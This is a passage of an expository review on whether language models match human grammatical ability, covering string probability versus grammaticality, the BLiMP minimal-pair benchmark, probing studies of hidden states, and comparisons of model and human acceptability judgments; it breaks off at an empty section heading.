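# Do Language Models Match Human Language Ability? Evidence on Syntax, Generalisation and Productivity

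## What is being compared: speakers, models and two standards of a match

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Since these programs began producing fluent text, linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have compared their language ability with that of human speakers. Researchers test how closely the programs follow the grammar of English or Mandarin, whether they extend patterns to new words, and how they perform on sentences that confuse people.

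There is little dispute that the strongest models of 2026 write fluent text in many languages. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) report in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, that Google trains its Gemini models on 140 languages and that machine translations sometimes equal or beat the work of professional translators. Open questions include how well models handle rare constructions, deeply nested sentences, invented words, and the thousands of languages that have little written text.

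### What a language model computes

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "So long and thanks for", one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "of" almost zero. To generate text, the program draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words (the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers comes to 27 tokens), but "word" is close enough for most purposes.

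Today's language models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Training means running enormous amounts of text through the network and adjusting the numbers so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. Nobody writes rules of grammar into the model, so it learns whatever grammar it follows by predicting words.

The same predictions give a score for a whole sentence. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each taken given the words before it:

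P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a chapter of the same textbook, gives an example using a toy model that predicts each word from only the one before it, based on counts of word pairs in queries to an old restaurant-guide system. The model calculates the probability of "I want English food" by multiplying 0.25 (for "I" as the opening word), 0.33 (for "want" after "I"), 0.0011 (for "English" after "want"), 0.5 (for "food" after "English") and 0.68 (for ending the sentence after "food"), which gives 0.000031.

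Multiplying enough of these probabilities gives a number too small for a computer to store, so programmers add their logarithms instead. The log probability of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its words. In natural logarithms, the restaurant sentence scores −1.39 − 1.11 − 6.81 − 0.69 − 0.39 = −10.39, and a score nearer to zero means a more probable sentence. A word's surprisal is its log probability with the sign flipped. "English" has by far the highest surprisal here, 6.81, because customers rarely asked for it.

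The toy model also gives "I want food" a probability of about 0.00036, some twelve times that of the longer sentence. The longer sentence is grammatical, but it has one more word, and that word is rare. Anyone who uses a model's probabilities to judge grammar has to account for sentence length and word frequency.

A base model is a model trained only to predict text. Given a question, it continues the text, often with an answer, because its training text contains many questions followed by answers. Developers usually train a model further, on hundreds of thousands of sample instructions and replies, until it reliably follows requests and holds a conversation. This produces a post-trained model. A reasoning model is a post-trained model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it to do this by rewarding successful attempts.

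Researchers can test a base model by measuring the probability it assigns to a sentence. They can also ask in plain English whether the sentence is a good one, but this makes sense only with a model that answers questions. Post-training also changes the probabilities, so a finding about a base model may not hold for the chat version built on it.

### Knowledge of a language and its use

The American linguist Noam Chomsky founded generative grammar, the attempt to write explicit rules that define all the sentences of a language. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), he distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion by someone who may be tired or distracted. A person who says "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" and immediately changes "is" to "are" has the competence but has made a performance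 error. Ordinary talk is full of such errors, along with false starts and sentences that change direction halfway.

Competence in this sense is mostly unconscious. Speakers follow rules they could not state, and Chomsky pointed out that their own account of what they know may be wrong. Asking a person or a program to explain a rule is therefore a different test from checking whether they follow it.

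Chomsky also took the subject of linguistic theory to be an ideal speaker-listener, who lives in a perfectly uniform community, knows its language completely and never runs out of memory, loses attention or makes mistakes. On this view, a grammar describes what this speaker knows, and a separate theory of performance adds the effects of memory and attention.

Not all linguists accept the division between competence and performance. Those who take a usage-based view, such as Joan Bybee, argue that what Chomsky calls competence grows out of use. Other critics complain that "performance" became a label for whatever a theory of grammar could not handle. People also disagree about whether a language model can have competence at all, but the two terms are useful to both sides.

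### Grammatical, acceptable, likely

A sentence is grammatical if it conforms to the rules of the language. It is acceptable to the degree that speakers find it natural and understand it at once, without what Chomsky called "paper-and-pencil analysis". The two properties usually go together, and nested sentences show them coming apart. Here is one of Chomsky's examples, shortened and built up in steps:

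- The man left.
- The man who the boy pointed out left.
- The man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out left.

Each step attaches a relative clause to a noun. If the rule allows the middle sentence, it also allows the last one, which has a definite meaning: the students recognized the boy, the boy pointed out the man, and the man left. Most readers still get lost in it. Chomsky considers it grammatical but barely acceptable, and attributes the difficulty to the reader's memory. A sentence can also be ungrammatical but seem acceptable. Many people hear a line of Paul McCartney's *Live and Let Die* as "this ever-changing world in which we live in" and don't notice the extra "in".

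Experimenters can observe acceptability but not grammaticality. They ask speakers to rate sentences, often from 1 to 7, or to choose the better of two, and then infer grammaticality from the answers, allowing for the effects of length, strain on memory and odd meanings. Chomsky doubted that any practical test could settle by itself whether a sentence is grammatical. He also thought that grammaticality comes in degrees, although many later linguists treat a sentence as either grammatical or not and apply degrees only to acceptability.

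Being likely is something else again. In 1957 Chomsky set these two strings side by side:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Both are nonsense, and presumably nobody had ever said or written either of them, so a statistical model based on what has occurred in English would rule out both on the same grounds. Yet English speakers recognise the first as a sentence. They read it aloud with a normal sentence melody and remember it easily, whereas they read the second like a list of unrelated words. Chomsky also noted that a listener may never have heard either "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile", and still knows at once that only "whale" could come next. He concluded that "grammatical" cannot mean "meaningful" or "probable".

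That argument targeted a model that works from counts of past occurrences. A neural network gives some probability to every string, even strings nobody has ever produced, so it can score the two differently. Even so, probability is not the same as grammaticality. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) argues that a string's probability depends both on the message behind it and on whether the string expresses that message grammatically. An ungrammatical sentence with an everyday message can easily be more probable than a grammatical sentence with a bizarre one.

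### Minimal pairs and BLiMP

Researchers get around the problem by holding the message still. They take two sentences that differ in one small change, which makes one of them ungrammatical:

- The cats annoy Tim.
- The cats annoys Tim.

This is a minimal pair. The two sentences are the same length and have nearly the same words and meaning, so a difference in their probability is mostly due to the grammar.

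The best-known collection of such pairs is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, introduced for English. It contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and each set tests one grammatical contrast. Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a script filled the templates with words from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. The sets fall into 12 categories, which the team checked against the topics of syntax textbooks. Five of the categories, with the team's own examples:

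| What the pair tests | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of subject and verb | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. |
| Agreement of reflexive pronouns | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. |
| Which verbs can take an object | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. |
| Where words like "ever" can stand | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. |
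| Phrases that a question word cannot leave ("islands") | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? |

A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing earns about 50%.

To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues had twenty self-reported native English speakers in the United States pick the better sentence in five pairs from each set. They kept a set in the benchmark only if the majority agreed with the linguists on at least four of its five pairs, and so dropped two sets.

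*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's template-generated sentences for often making little sense and being too similar in structure. Warstadt and colleagues concede that their script sometimes produces sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argue that both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so the difference between them still comes from the grammar. That seems right for any single pair, but it doesn't address the similarity between pairs. A thousand pairs from one template come closer to testing one structure many times than to testing a thousand different sentences.

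### Human-level and human-like

A model can match people in two senses. It is human-level if it scores as well as they do, and human-like if it shows the same pattern of successes and errors.

A system that could always tell who pointed out whom in the nested sentence about the man, the boy and the students, even with ten levels of nesting instead of three, would more than meet the human-level standard. But it would not be human-like, because people get such sentences wrong, and more often as the nesting deepens. A system can also match people's scores without being human-like. If people and a system each judged 90 sentences out of 100 correctly, but the people missed ten tangled nested sentences and the system missed ten of the "cats annoys" kind, the system would be making mistakes that hardly any adult native speaker would make. A system can also be human-like but below human level, if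 it makes the same kinds of mistakes as people but more often.

Which standard to apply depends on what the model is for. A company that sells translation software doesn't need its model to make human errors, but a psychologist using a model to study how people process language does, because those errors are some of the best clues to the process. Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance complicates the comparison further, because his ideal speaker-listener never gets lost in a nested sentence either. A model that never errs may therefore perform unlike any living person and still agree with everyone about what the rules allow.

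Both standards also need a human score to compare against, and the choice of score can decide the result. In the BLiMP validation, individuals agreed with the linguists' labels 88.6% of the time on average, while the majority vote of the twenty participants agreed 96.4% of the time. The labels stand in for an idealised speaker, who by definition scores 100%. A model that scored 92% would be above the average individual but below both the majority vote and the idealised speaker.

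Part of the gap between those figures is surely carelessness. Participants earned 25 cents for five judgments, which Warstadt and colleagues estimated would take one to two minutes. Different people slip on different sentences, so a vote cancels many of the slips and better reflects the knowledge that speakers share, while the individual figure better reflects what one person does on the spot. Some participants who "fail" a pair may simply have a different grammar, because the labels follow mainstream American English and a few of the contrasts do not hold in every dialect.

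The time people are given also matters. Most people can work out a triply nested sentence only if they have a pencil and a few minutes. Some experimenters show a sentence one word at a time and remove each word as the next appears, while others leave the whole sentence on the screen. A language model has the whole preceding text as input at every word, and a reasoning model also has something like the pencil and paper. If such a model outscores people who saw each word once, the result may reflect memory more than grammar. It is fairer to let people reread and take notes when the aim is to compare knowledge of the language. Hurried readers are the right comparison when the aim is to find out whether a model reads as people do, and the model then has to reproduce their mistakes as well.

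## Grammaticality and probability: reading grammatical knowledge from a model

An English speaker who reads "The cats annoys Tim" can tell it is wrong without seeing the correct version. A minimal-pair test is easier, because the model only has to rank two versions of a sentence. Critics regard this as a double standard, and some conclude that language models do not distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones at all.

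### The threshold argument

The linguist Evelina Leivada and two co-authors turned this complaint into an argument in 2024. It has four steps:

1. Speakers judge sentences one at a time and need no second version for comparison.
2. If a model's probabilities reflected grammaticality, they would allow the same kind of judgment. There would be some cut-off, with grammatical sentences above it and ungrammatical ones below.
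3. There is no such cut-off. When researchers pool many sentences of both kinds, the two ranges of probability overlap heavily.
4. So the probabilities do not show that a model has the distinction.

Some critics go further than the fourth step. The linguist Roni Katzir wrote in 2023 that the difference between the likely and the grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) conclude only that probabilities are too blunt to show whether models have the distinction, and that anyone who believes they do must demonstrate it some other way.

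Their evidence is an experiment with 50 ordinary sentences, each of which they changed only at the end:

| Ending | Example |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | John was craving a glass of cold water. |
| Less frequent | John was craving a glass of cold beer. |
| Odd in the situation | John was craving a glass of cold tears. |
| Odd in meaning | John was craving a glass of cold laptops. |
| Ungrammatical | John was craving a glass of water cold. |

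The team measured how much surprisal each change added to the ordinary sentence in eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). They reasoned that if surprisal tracked grammar, "water cold" should add the most. But "cold laptops" added more in all eight models, and in seven of them "cold tears" and "water cold" did not differ reliably. The team compares the usual practice to concluding from a diner's grimace that a dish has too much salt, when too much oregano would cause the same grimace.

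This shows that we can't identify the cause of a drop in probability from the drop alone, but not that grammar has no effect on the probabilities. "Water cold" added far more surprisal than "cold beer" in every model, and the experiment tested only one kind of grammatical error, a noun and adjective in the wrong order.

### Messages and errors

In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Jennifer Hu, Ethan Wilcox and three co-authors reply to the threshold argument. They accept that no probability cut-off separates grammatical from ungrammatical strings, but argue that grammatical knowledge would not produce one.

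Their reasoning starts from how a sentence comes about. A speaker has a message, m, and puts it into words either according to the rules (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). To get the probability of a string s, they add up all the ways it could have arisen, over every message and both values of g:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

P(m) is the probability that someone wants to express the message m, P(g | m) is the probability that they express it grammatically (or ungrammatically), and P(s | m, g) is the probability that they then produce the string s.

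Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one correct string, which keeps the mathematics manageable. English allows both "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents", so they treat the choice of wording as part of the message. A string is then grammatical if it is the correct string for some message, and an ungrammatical string can only arise by error.

They also need a model of errors. Errors are rare, with a small probability ε (epsilon), and at each step a speaker could make any of K different ones, so the probability of one particular error is about ε/K. Two particular errors have a probability of about (ε/K)², and so on. After some simplification, this gives:

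- P(grammatical string) ≈ P(m)
- P(string with one error) ≈ (ε/K) × P(m)

In both lines, m is the most likely message behind the string.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that speakers make an error in one sentence out of a hundred (ε = 0.01) and that ten errors are possible and equally likely (K = 10), so each has a probability of one in a thousand. Suppose also that one sentence in a million is about a barking dog, and one in a hundred billion is about a yodelling otter.

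| Message | Without error | With one error |
|---|---|---|
| A dog is barking | The dog is barking: 10⁻⁶ | The dog are barking: 10⁻⁹ |
| An otter is yodelling | The otter is yodelling: 10⁻¹¹ | The otter are yodelling: 10⁻¹⁴ |

In each row, the grammatical sentence is a thousand times more probable than the ungrammatical one. But "The dog are barking" is a hundred times more probable than "The otter is yodelling", so any cut-off low enough to include the otter sentence also includes the faulty dog sentence. These are the probabilities of a speaker who knows the rule and occasionally slips. The lack of a cut-off is therefore not evidence that the speaker lacks the rule, and the second step of the threshold argument fails.

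Real models behave like this too. In slides by the linguist Futrell (2026), GPT-2, a small model from 2019, assigns a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ to the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" and about 2⁻⁵⁵ to the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired". The ungrammatical sentence is therefore about 64 times as probable. When the two sentences have nearly the same content, the grammatical one is more probable. For example, "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" is about 3.25 times as probable as "The key to the cabinets are rusty".

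A minimal pair can be misleading even when its sentences differ by a single letter. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", although only the second is grammatical. Hu and colleagues explain that people talk about one moon far more often than about several, and the most likely message behind "The moon emerge" is about one moon. It should therefore be compared with "The moon emerges". The sentences in a minimal pair need to match in their likely message as well as their letters.

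No cut-off on plain probability can separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones unless the model gives every ungrammatical string a probability of exactly zero. The probabilities of all possible strings add up to 1, so at most a million strings can have a probability of one in a million or more. But there are infinitely many grammatical sentences, because a sentence can always be made longer. If a model gives an ungrammatical string any probability above zero, infinitely many grammatical sentences must therefore be less probable than that string. A model that gave all ungrammatical strings zero probability would be a poor model of real text, which contains plenty of errors.

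Models write almost nothing but grammatical sentences, even though their probabilities separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences badly. With the invented numbers, all the ungrammatical strings together have a probability of 1%, so a program that draws sentences at random from that speaker's distribution produces an error only once in a hundred sentences. A cut-off still separates the two kinds badly because it is applied to strings one by one, and many individual errors are more probable than many good sentences about otters.

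### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues derive three predictions from the formula and test them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Mandarin Chinese from existing collections, including BLiMP. They use four base models. The English models are GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta. The Chinese models are a GPT-2 trained on Chinese text and a smaller Llama 3 adapted to Chinese.

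The first prediction is that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rise and fall together. If probability depends on the message as well as on grammar, a faulty sentence about a dog should get a higher probability than a faulty sentence about an otter, just as the correct versions do. If it depended only on grammar, all ungrammatical sentences would get the same probability, close to zero. The team found a strong correlation in both languages. As they expected, it was generally weaker when the two sentences differed more in meaning. They measured this difference by converting each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. The correlation is weak evidence about grammar, though, since almost any model would give similar probabilities to two sentences with nearly the same words.

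The second prediction is that sentence pairs with a larger gap in log probability should also have a larger gap in human ratings. Hu and colleagues assume that a sentence's rating and its log probability both depend on how plausible the message is and how bad the error is. The two sentences in a pair share a message, so subtracting one's score from the other's leaves only the effect of the error. They tested the prediction against published seven-point ratings of sentences from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and from a textbook of Chinese syntax, and the two gaps correlated in both languages.

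Again, the link should weaken as the sentences in a pair differ more in meaning. It did in English, but the Chinese data did not clearly show this. Hu and colleagues suggest several reasons, including a poorer measure of meaning for Chinese and possible differences in what Chinese speakers respond to. The small amount of data may also be a reason. The team sorted only 213 Chinese pairs into ten groups by difference in meaning, leaving at most about twenty pairs in each group.

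The third prediction is that probability will separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once they are pooled. The usual measure of separation is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. It is 0.5 if the score does no better than chance and 1 if the separation is perfect. The dog and otter sentences form four grammatical–ungrammatical pairings, and the grammatical sentence scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. When each sentence is compared only with its own partner, the grammatical one always scores higher. In the real data, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher score in about 80% of matched pairs, but the AUC never exceeded 0.75.

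Leivada and colleagues would predict the same overlap, so the overlap doesn't favour either side and can't be used as evidence against the models. The evidence that models are sensitive to grammar comes from the 80% and from the agreement with human ratings.

### Correcting for length and rare words

Perhaps a cut-off would appear if researchers removed the effects of sentence length and word frequency. Hu and colleagues tried plain log probability and four corrected scores. The simplest correction averages the log probability over the sentence's tokens. Two others compare the model's probability for the sentence with the probability it would have if its tokens were picked at random, either with equal chance or according to their overall frequency.

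The fourth, the syntactic log-odds ratio or SLOR, corrects for length and frequency at once:

SLOR(s) = (1/N) × Σ [log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁) − log P(wₙ)]

N is the number of tokens, and P(wₙ) is how often the token occurs in text generally. Each term in the sum measures how much the preceding words raise the probability of the next one above its usual rate. Suppose "otter" makes up one in a million words of English, and a model gives it a probability of one in ten thousand after "In the river we saw an". The context makes the word a hundred times more likely, so its term is log 100, or about 4.6. A word whose probability the context doesn't change adds nothing, however rare it is.

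SLOR and the average per token separated the sentences best, but neither had an AUC above 0.75. These corrections help because they remove some of the variation between messages, though they can't remove all of it. For example, SLOR allows for "otter" and "yodelling" being rare words, but not for how rarely anyone puts the two together.

### Looking inside the network

Hu and colleagues' reply shows that a model with poor separation could still have the distinction, but not that any model does. The g in the formula is part of the researchers' description, and a network might produce suitable probabilities without anything inside it that corresponds to g.

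Researchers look for such a thing with probes. As a network processes a sentence, each layer turns each token into a list of numbers, typically a few thousand, called a hidden state. A probe is a small, separate program trained to predict a label, such as "grammatical", from this list. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and compares the total with a cut-off. This is the kind of cut-off that the threshold argument required, applied to the network's hidden states instead of its probabilities.

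Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 English sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and old books. They made a corrupted copy of each where they could, by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five consecutive words. For example, deleting two words turned "They allowed this country to be credible" into "They allowed to be credible". They then trained linear probes on the hidden state at each sentence's last token to tell originals from copies, in six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

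The researchers tested these probes on collections that linguists built, which contain much subtler errors. On BLiMP pairs, string probability (here averaged per token) picked the grammatical sentence 75–80% of the time, depending on the model, and the probe did so 80–88% of the time. The probe's best score is close to the 88.6% that individual people scored in the BLiMP validation. With the BLiMP sentences pooled, the probe's AUC was between 0.71 and 0.79, compared with about 0.6 for string probability. The probe also scored higher than string probability on CoLA, a collection of 10,657 single sentences. String probability remained better, however, on BLiMP's pairs for reflexive pronouns and for ellipsis (the omission of words that the context supplies).

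It is unsurprising that the probe has some advantage, since it learned from tens of thousands of labelled examples and the string probabilities did not use the labels. But the labelled errors were made by altering sentences at random and look little like "The cats licked itself", so the probe must have learned to detect something that both kinds of error share.

The probe could be detecting oddness rather than ungrammaticality, the same problem that "cold laptops" posed for probability. Wang and colleagues therefore tested it on pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but only one is plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe was worse than string probability at picking the plausible sentence, as we would expect if it responds mainly to grammar.

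The probe, trained only on English, also worked to some extent in other languages. These are the AUC figures for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google:

| Language | String probability | English-trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The Russian figure for string probability is below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. This is possible under the formula because the ungrammatical sentences in a collection may express more common messages than the grammatical ones.

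Dutch minimal pairs are the exception, as string probability picked the right sentence more often than the probe did in all four models that the team tested on other languages. It scored 86% against the probe's 84% in Gemma 2 9B, and 82% against 73% in the smaller Gemma 2 model. String probability should do best on minimal pairs, since both sentences convey the same message. But that can't fully explain the Dutch result, because the probe did better on the Chinese pairs, with 75% against 62% in Gemma 2 9B.

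Transfer from languages other than English was much weaker. Probes trained on one of the other six languages and tested on the rest reached an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.60. Wang and colleagues suspect that English dominates the models' training text and therefore their internal organisation. But they ran this comparison on only one small model, and the training sentences differed between languages.

### A simpler probe, and what probes leave open

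A probe with thousands of adjustable weights may learn a task itself instead of finding an answer already present in the network. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, reduce this risk with a simpler probe. They average the hidden states of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately and subtract one average from the other. This gives a single direction in the space of hidden states, and they classify a new sentence by its position along that direction. They did this for 25 base models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

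Li and Kim built the probe from example sentences in the syntax literature and tested it on BLiMP's 67 sets. It clearly beat chance on 13% of the sets in the smallest model and 94% in the largest. On minimal pairs, it did worse than string probability in small models, by up to 13 points, and better in some large ones, by up to 7 points. Wang and colleagues got better results partly because they chose the best layer of each network, usually one in the middle, while Li and Kim always used the last.

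Li and Kim also checked whether the probe was detecting probability. They built it using grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of their collection and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth, so a probe that tracked probability would have failed on new sentences. The actual probe's accuracy fell by at most about 3 points. In sentences like "These dogs likes to jump", probes also found a signal at the error ("likes") but not at the word before it.

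A probe built on plausible sentences lost only about one point of accuracy on average when tested on implausible ones. In the Llama models, a probe built on English worked nearly as well as one built on the test language, but in two of the three other models it worked much worse. Even in the five models with the strongest signal, the successful probes classified only about two-thirds of English sentences correctly.

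Together, the two studies make it hard to argue that language models lack the distinction entirely. The models' hidden states contain a signal that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences and is distinct from both probability and plausibility. At least in models of this size, that signal is still far from a speaker's judgment. Probes need access to a network's internal values, so both studies used models that anyone can download. The signal grew with model size across Li and Kim's 25 models, but neither study tested models near the size of the largest ones in 2026.

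A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. A network's hidden states might differ between good and bad sentences as a by-product of some other computation, without affecting which word the network predicts next. To test this, researchers could alter the hidden state along the probe's direction and check whether the predictions change as expected. Neither study did this. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is missing, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that a weighted sum can't detect.

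Even a perfect probe would show only whether a sentence is grammatical. It might label "The cats annoys Tim" ungrammatical without revealing whether the network linked "annoys" to "cats" or represented "cats" as the subject. Li and Kim leave open how a sentence comes to be classified as grammatical or ungrammatical, and whether that depends on any representation of its structure.

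## Acceptability: whether models judge sentences as people do

Researchers ask speakers to judge sentences because they can't get string probabilities or hidden states from people. They can ask a post-trained model the same questions and compare the answers. In published comparisons, models have ranged from little better than guessing to better than the average person. Some of that range comes from progress in the models, and some from differences in how researchers asked the questions.

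### Four ways to get a judgment

| Method | What the judge gets | What it takes besides grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | One sentence, and the question whether it is grammatical or natural | Knowing what "grammatical" means, and deciding how odd a sentence must be to earn a "no" |
| Rating | One sentence and a scale, such as 1 to 7 | Understanding the question and using the numbers consistently |
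| Forced choice | Two sentences, and the question which is better | Understanding the question and not favouring whichever sentence comes first |
| Comparing probabilities | Two sentences and no question | Nothing |

Comparing probabilities works only with models whose probabilities researchers can read, which rules out people and most commercial models. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) calls the other methods metalinguistic tasks, meaning tasks about language itself. These tasks draw on more than the unconscious knowledge that speakers use when they talk.

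### The exchange in PNAS

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) started a dispute in PNAS with *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. They tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, davinci-002 and davinci-003, and an early ChatGPT on 80 English sentences, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each of eight phenomena, including nested clauses and adjective order. They asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times about every sentence, and asked 80 native speakers the same question, with ten speakers for each phenomenon.

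The models were right 57% of the time and answered "yes" 75% of the time. Davinci-003 was the most extreme, with 89% "yes" answers and 56% accuracy. Since half the sentences were ungrammatical, it must have been right on about 95% of the grammatical sentences and only 17% of the ungrammatical ones. People did not differ reliably from the models on grammatical sentences but did far better on ungrammatical ones.

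A leaning towards "yes" can produce this pattern even in a judge who knows the grammar well. Here are invented counts for three judges, who each see 100 grammatical and 100 ungrammatical sentences:

| Judge | "Yes" to grammatical | "Yes" to ungrammatical | Right on grammatical | Right on ungrammatical | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, no leaning | 80 | 20 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Ben, leans to "yes" | 97 | 58 | 97% | 42% | 69.5% |
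| Cleo, guesses, mostly "yes" | 90 | 90 | 90% | 10% | 50% |

Ana and Ben are equally good at telling the two kinds of sentence apart, but Ben has to be surer before he answers "no". The measure d′ ("d-prime") separates this ability from a leaning towards "yes" or "no". It converts a judge's "yes" rates for the two kinds of sentence into positions on a bell curve and takes the distance between them. Ana and Ben both score about 1.68, and Cleo scores 0. Dentella and colleagues found a d′ of about 0.63 for the models, the score of an unbiased judge who is right about 62% of the time. The "yes" bias explains why the models' errors were so lopsided, but they would have done poorly even without it.

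The answers were also unstable. On average, nearly two of the ten answers to a sentence went against the model's majority answer. At the default settings that Dentella and colleagues used, a model normally draws its words at random, so one that gives "yes" a probability of 80% will answer "no" about twice in ten tries. The team had nevertheless expected models to be at least as consistent as people, because models don't get tired or distracted. The instability didn't cause the low accuracy. When the team kept only the majority answer for each sentence, the share of "yes" answers rose to 85%.

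Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, a letter to the same journal, objected that the question also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. They paired each of the 80 sentences with a new one that differed only in the relevant point of grammar, and compared the probabilities the models gave the two. The models now scored at or near 100% on everything except the nested sentences, on which people had scored only 47%. For the two GPT-3 models, the more probable a sentence was relative to its partner, the more people had accepted it, with a correlation of 0.74 for davinci-002 and 0.67 for davinci-003.

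The letter also questioned whether Dentella and colleagues had classified the sentences correctly. Some of the sentences they counted as ungrammatical use "themselves" for one person, which many English speakers now accept. They also counted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, though 43% of participants accepted them.

Finally, the people had pressed one of two keys, whereas the models had replied freely. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the exact instructions the people had seen, the "yes" bias disappeared in every model but davinci-002. Both GPT-3 models still did little better than chance. Hu and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which did better than the people when scored with the original answer key.

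Leivada, Günther and Dentella replied in PNAS that Hu and colleagues had overestimated the models by holding them and people to different standards. This objection, also raised against minimal pairs, is fair for the probability results, but it does not apply to the test with identical instructions, in which GPT-4 saw one sentence at a time, as people did. The low scores therefore seem specific to the GPT-3 models, at least for these 80 sentences.

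### The same choices for people and models

Another way to hold models and people to the same standard is to have people choose between two sentences as well. In 2013, Jon Sprouse, Carson Schütze and Diogo Almeida took 148 contrasts from articles in *Linguistic Inquiry* and collected judgments from 936 people, using two rating tasks and a forced choice. In *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) gave all three tasks to the February 2023 version of ChatGPT, running each item 50 times.

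| Task | Correlation between ChatGPT and laypeople | Contrasts on which ChatGPT agreed with linguists | Contrasts on which laypeople agreed with linguists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate against a reference sentence worth 100 | 0.69 | 73–91% | 86–92% |
| Rate from 1 to 7 | 0.72 | 75–95% | 87–93% |
| Choose the better of two | 0.39 | 88–89% | 91–94% |

A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The agreement figures are ranges because the team tried several statistical tests of whether the grammatical sentences did better. Their preferred estimate, from the forced-choice task, is 89% agreement for ChatGPT and 91% for laypeople.

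The correlation is lowest in the forced choice, even though ChatGPT and the people were right almost equally often (88% and 89%). Much of the correlation in the rating tasks comes from broad agreement that some kinds of sentence sound better than others, whereas the forced choice tests only the contrast within each pair. In some pairs, more than 90% of the people chose one sentence and ChatGPT chose the other more than 90% of the time. For example, people preferred "A surfer cuter than my husband came along the beach", while ChatGPT preferred "A cuter surfer than my husband came along the beach".

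In *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, Liu and Reiter (2026) repeated the forced-choice task with five models, including GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People chose the linguists' preferred sentence about 93% of the time, and most of the models chose it more often. Telling a model to act as a linguist or as an ordinary participant made little difference.

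Liu and Reiter also sorted the contrasts into BLiMP's categories. People had the most trouble with ellipsis (about 80%), whereas the models had the most trouble with binding, the rules for which noun a word like "himself" refers to. One difficult pair was:

- Jack asked Sally to be allowed to take care of himself.
- Jack asked Sally to be allowed to take care of herself.

Jack is the one asking for permission, so only "himself" works. Liu and Reiter suggest that the models chose "herself" because Sally is the nearer name. Models also differed from people on quantifiers, words like "all" and "every", although some scored higher than people on average. Liu and Reiter conclude that models are less reliable where grammar depends on more complex structure and meaning. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited, because only seven contrasts concern binding, only three concern quantifiers, and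 49 fit none of the categories.

Their comparison also shows the difference between the human-level and human-like standards. They measured how far each model's category scores were from the spread of people's scores. Llama 4 Maverick was the closest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the furthest, because it was right almost every time and people were not. The correlation between models and people was 0.63 to 0.92 across categories, depending on the model and the instructions, but only 0.39 to 0.58 across individual sentence pairs.

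### Ratings of damaged sentences

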